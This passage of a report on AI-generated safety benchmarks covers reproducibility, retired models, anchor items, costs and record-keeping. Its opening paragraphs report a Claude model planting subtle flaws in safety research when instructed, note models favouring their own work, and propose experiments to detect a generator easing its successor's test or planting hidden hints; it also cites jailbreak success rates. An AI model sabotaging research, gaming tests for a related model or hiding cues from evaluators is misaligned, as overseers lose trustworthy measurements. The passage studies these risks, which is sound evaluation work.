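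Bloom reports two related results. When instructed to sabotage AI safety research in subtle ways, a Claude model planted small but serious flaws in its work. This shows that a model can do something of this kind when told to, but not whether one would do it unprompted. The judge also reported sabotage in 14% of the scenarios for the model without the instruction, but that is about seven transcripts, and the task was not writing benchmarks.

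In the other result, models had to choose between several options, one of which was supposedly their own work. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less often when it had more time to reason, mainly because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. A generator might do the same if it recognised that it was writing its successor's test, or it might use that information to its advantage.

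A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether a generator makes tests easier for its successor. Researchers would have one generator write two sets of items from the same definition. For the first set, they would tell it that its successor will take the test and that a poor result will delay the successor's release. For the second set, they would tell it the same about an unrelated model. Targets unrelated to the generator would then answer both sets without seeing these instructions. If the generator made the first set easier, these targets should get higher safety scores on it. Each set would need about 1,090 items, as in the proposed experiment on generator size.

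Detecting hints that only the generator's relatives understand would take a further step. An unrelated model could reword both sets, which should remove most hints in the wording, and a relative of the generator and other targets could then take the original and reworded versions. If rewording lowered the relative's score more than the other targets' scores, that would show that the original wording had helped the relative. Familiar style could also cause this difference, but it should do so equally in both sets. Only a larger difference in the set written for the successor would suggest that the generator had planted hints.

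## Cost and reproducibility

Most of the checks proposed so far involve running a generator more than once, sometimes months or years apart. A team can do this only if the generator is still available and the work is affordable.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

A researcher can try to reproduce a benchmark result in three ways. A rerun tests the same target models on the saved items. A same-recipe rebuild uses the original generator, instructions and sources to write new items. A replication tests whether the conclusion holds on new items, regardless of who or what wrote them.

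| | Needs the original generator? | Also needs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | No | The saved items, the targets and the judge | The published scores |
| Same-recipe rebuild | Yes | The instructions, settings, sources and filter models | How much the results vary from one run of the recipe to the next |
| Replication | No | A definition of the behaviour and any competent writer | Whether the finding depends on the original items |

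Suppose a benchmark finds that larger models in a family are less safe, and the model that generated its items later becomes unavailable. Researchers can still rerun the saved items and try to replicate the finding with another generator. But they can no longer measure how much the results vary between runs of the original generator, so it's harder to tell whether a different result comes from the new generator or from that normal variation.

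*Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tests whether models with a memory tell users what they want to hear, says its reproducibility lies in the benchmark "rather than in any single measurement". The saved items can be used to test future models. But several of the models the paper tested are closed and could be withdrawn at any time, and nobody could then check their published scores.

Rebuilding a benchmark with the same recipe also requires the original sources. For SSP-Bench, Deniz and colleagues query Wikipedia and a database of AI incidents again in every run instead of saving a copy. An edit to either source can therefore change the items even if the generator and random seeds stay the same. Their privacy test is easier to rebuild because a program fills in fixed templates without using a generator.

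### Same model, different output

Storing an open-weight model's parameters guarantees access to it, but not identical output. Models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates, so the researcher also has to fix the random seed. Even then, the output can differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Different chips and software can add the same numbers in a different order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may change too.

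Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured how much output varies between identical requests. Sarkar asked eight open models, all running on one commercial service, to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. Sarkar sent each request two to five times and calculated the overlap between the lists, which is the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries. For example, two lists of eight entries with six in common have an overlap of 6/10, or 0.6.

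The average overlap ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 across models, and the entries differed between runs for 72% of the combinations of prompt and model. The task was fairly easy because the prompts marked most of their rules explicitly. On real prompts without such marks, the average overlap was only 0.22. A generator has far more freedom when it invents a scenario, so rebuilding a benchmark with the same recipe will rarely reproduce the original items. Reproducing the ranking is a more realistic aim, and SSP-Bench mostly did so between runs.

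Whether a ranking replicates also depends on how stable it was in the original results. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, the least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the most consistent one stayed first in only 68%. A replication that put a different model first would therefore not be surprising.

### When a model disappears

The service withdrew four of Sarkar's eight models within ten weeks. All were open models, so someone with the weights could run them elsewhere, though perhaps on different software and hardware. A builder who relies on an open-weight generator should therefore save the weights, not just the name of a service that offers them.

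Another model, a version of DeepSeek, returned nothing usable in 27 logged attempts. The testing software's time limit was probably too short, but the service retired the model before Sarkar could confirm this.

Outsiders can't save the weights of a closed model, so they can't rerun a test after losing access to it. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks in seven African languages for *TukaBench*. They lost access to two target models, Grok-3 and Grok-4, during the study and report only the results they already had. A model's successor is a poor substitute for it. In one set of results, the jailbreaks in African languages succeeded 31.5% of the time on Grok-3 and 9.0% on Grok-4.

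TukaBench also shows why access to the generator may not be enough to reproduce a benchmark. People wrote its new harmful prompts, and those that GPT-5.2 easily refused were removed. The prompts are public, so anyone can use them to test new models, but repeating the original selection would require GPT-5.2.

Few documented cases exist of an unavailable generator preventing a benchmark from being rebuilt, probably because few people try. The 2022 power-seeking questions are nearly such a case. Their generator was an in-house Anthropic model, so outsiders couldn't complete the later comparison by giving it the same topics as the new generator.

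*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) points out that a paper can give the exact model, version, date and prompts and still be impossible to reproduce once the model is no longer available. It cites a review of more than 4,600 medical studies in which OpenAI's models made up about 66% of the models evaluated.

### What an open generator gives up

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, warn that the closed models they used may become unavailable. They also measured how well open models could do the same job. Each generator wrote 500 general chatbot questions, a judge graded the answers of 22 models, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with one based on people's votes. The table gives the share of the 231 pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order:

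| Generator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Llama-3.3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.3% | 77.9% |

Claude's questions gave the best ranking when Claude was the judge, but those from Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better when Llama was the judge. Questions from the smallest Qwen model trailed those from the largest by only 5 pairs with one judge and 11 with the other. Using a small judge reduced agreement more, from 85.3% to 74.5% when Qwen2.5-3B graded the answers to Claude's questions.

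This is encouraging for anyone who wants a generator they can store. It's weaker evidence about safety benchmarks, because the questions tested general ability and a ranking of 22 very different models is fairly easy to reproduce.

### One generator, two names

A benchmark's record of its generator can be wrong even when the builder has tried to be thorough. *Tiny QA Benchmark++* (Koc, 2025) describes a set of very small factual quizzes for quick checks of language models. The main text names the generator as OpenAI's o3-mini, but an appendix gives it as gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a different OpenAI model, "referred to as o3-mini".

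The reported settings don't establish whether the generator was GPT-3.5 or o3-mini. Koc says the temperature was 1.0 because OpenAI's reasoning models require that value, which fits o3-mini but not GPT-3.5. However, Koc explains the choice of generator by discussing the price and quality of GPT-3.5. Anyone rebuilding the quizzes would have to guess which model to use, and Koc did not use a fixed seed for every run.

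A program calculates a hash for each quiz item, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Users can check the hash to confirm that an item is intact, but they can't tell from it which model wrote the item.

The number of items is worth recording too. The quiz is labelled as having 40 English questions, but its scores include 93.3%, 83.3% and 73.3%, which are possible with 30 questions (28, 25 and 22 correct) but not with 40.

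Even a correct model name can be too vague, because companies often update models without renaming them. A dated version such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 is more precise than "GPT-3.5" or "ChatGPT". *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of research on closed models, found that 192 papers (about 91%) reported their prompts but only 113 (about 53%) provided code. Many identified the model only by the dates of the experiments.

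### Benchmarks that keep changing

Some benchmarks replace their items so that developers can't train on them. The testing platform aiXamine regenerates its SSPBench Safety test periodically and always uses the latest version. Scores from different dates are therefore hard to compare. If one model scored 84% in spring and another scores 80% in autumn, the second model may be less safe or the new items may be harder. The difficulty could easily change, because the pipeline chooses items partly by how a panel of models responds to them.

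School examiners face the same problem when they set a new paper each year, and one solution is to include some questions from the previous paper. These shared questions are called anchor items. The description of SSPBench Safety doesn't mention any, but here is how they could work, with invented scores:

| | 500 anchor items | 500 other items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old target, spring version | 86% | 82% | 84% |
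| New target, autumn version | 86% | 74% | 80% |

The two targets did equally well on the anchors, the items they shared, so the new items are probably harder. If the new target had also scored lower on the anchors, it would probably be less safe. Even with 500 anchors, the margin of error is about 4 points either way if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. That is enough to rule out an 8-point decline in safety but not a 3-point one.

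Anchors only work while they stay secret. If the new target has trained on them, it may do well on the anchors and badly on everything else, which would produce the scores in the table. A builder could replace only some of the anchors in each version, so that each version still shares items with the one before, but small errors would then add up over many versions.

The builder can also store a few open-weight models as fixed reference targets and test them on every version of the benchmark with the same judge. Because the models don't change, any shift in their scores comes from changes in the items, apart from random variation. This method needs no secret anchors, but the change in difficulty for old reference models may differ from the change for a much newer target.

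### What builders report spending

Von Arx and colleagues spent an average of $3.90 in model fees and two hours of running time on each code-security scenario. All 40 scenarios cost less than $160 in total, and most of the money went on rewriting tests and attacks until they worked. The researchers estimate that a person needs 15 minutes to check a scenario, compared with three hours to build one by hand. These figures exclude testing the targets, each of which had to write 560 programs.

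Pombal and colleagues paid about $5 for 500 English questions, or one cent each. They compare this with $500 for a benchmark selected from real users' questions and over $100,000 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The comparison somewhat overstates the generator's cost advantage, because GPQA required expert knowledge and correct answers, which the generated chatbot questions did not.

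SafetyFlow took 93.95 hours, just under four days, to produce 23,446 prompts. Zhu and colleagues had already collected the two million texts it started from, so this time excludes much of the work. They give no cost in dollars, but the running times and numbers of graphics processors (GPUs) they list for each step come to about 720 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would be about $1,440, or 6 cents per prompt, before any fees for commercial models. Only 60% of complete runs succeeded. If every failed run took the full time and had to be restarted from the beginning, the expected time to get one successful run would be about six and a half days.

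A benchmark's cost depends as much on the number of items as on the price of each. Zhu's team concluded that stable scores required about 22,500 prompts, while Pombal's team found that going from 100 questions to 500 improved agreement with the human ranking by only 2.5 points. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the smaller versions of SafetyFlow contained harder prompts, so size and difficulty changed together. A rough ranking of very different models also needs fewer items than a precise score.

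### A sample budget

Suppose a team needs 1,000 valid single-turn requests, and 60% of a small open-weight generator's candidates are valid, compared with 90% of a frontier generator's. Each candidate uses 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and a person paid $30 an hour spends one minute checking it. This example assumes round prices of $0.10 per million tokens for the small model, and $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for the frontier model.

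The team then tests 20 frontier targets and uses a frontier judge. A short answer is 500 tokens, and a long one, including the target's reasoning, is 5,000.

| Cost | Small open-weight generator | Frontier generator |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates needed | 1,667 | 1,111 |
| Generation | $0.22 | $14 |
| Human checking | $833 | $556 |
| Testing 20 targets, short answers | $390 | $390 |
| Testing 20 targets, long answers | $2,640 | $2,640 |

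The small generator saves about $14 in fees but adds $278 in checking costs, because people have to reject more of its items. Even without human checking, it would save only about $14. Price is therefore a poor reason to choose a small model for simple prompts. Better reasons are that the team can store the model and that it may refuse less often.

Human checking is the largest cost when answers are short and there are fewer than about 29 targets. When answers are long, testing costs more than checking once there are five or more targets. Using specialists would make checking more expensive. If a doctor at $150 an hour needed five minutes per candidate, checking the frontier generator's items would cost nearly $14,000.

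Generation can become the largest cost of building a benchmark when each item needs many rounds of repair. For the 40 code-security scenarios, generation comes to $156. At $30 an hour, having people check all 40 would cost $300, but checking only six would cost $45.

Under these assumptions, full regeneration tests also look affordable. Choi and Kwon used four targets and only 51 of their 351 scenarios, in a multiple-choice format that needs no judge. Rewriting all 351 updates with a frontier model and testing the same four targets would cost less than $200, even with long answers.

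### Permission to publish

Generated items may come with legal restrictions. Pombal and colleagues list freedom from usage restrictions as a possible advantage of open models, but each open-weight model has its own licence. Commercial providers have commonly barred customers from using a model's output to train competing models, which is awkward for a public benchmark that anyone can train on. A safety team also needs to know whether the provider allows requests for harmful text. Terms change, so the team should read and save those in force when it generates the items.

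The benchmark builder's own licence can also limit later checks. Koc released the human-written questions under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, but released the generated quizzes under a licence that permits only non-commercial evaluation and forbids derivatives. The ban on derivatives could stop other researchers from publishing a corrected answer key or a reworded version.

### What to record about the generator

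A benchmark should publish at least the following facts about its generator:

- The exact model version, the company or service that ran it, and the dates of generation. For an open-weight model, this includes a hash of the weights and any compression.
- The full instructions, example items, temperature, other sampling settings and random seeds, along with the software and hardware if the team ran the model itself.
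- Which model wrote, repaired, filtered and labelled each item, and whether any of these models or their known relatives are among the targets or judges.
- A saved copy of the source material, or a precise reference to the version used.
- The rejected candidates and the reason for each rejection, with refusals listed separately.
- The number of items, a hash for each one and a version number for the whole set. If the benchmark changes over time, the record should also say how many anchor items each version shares with the last, even if the items themselves stay secret.
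- The model fees, computing time and hours of human checking, and how many items people actually checked.
- The provider's terms on the date of generation, and the licence for the finished items.
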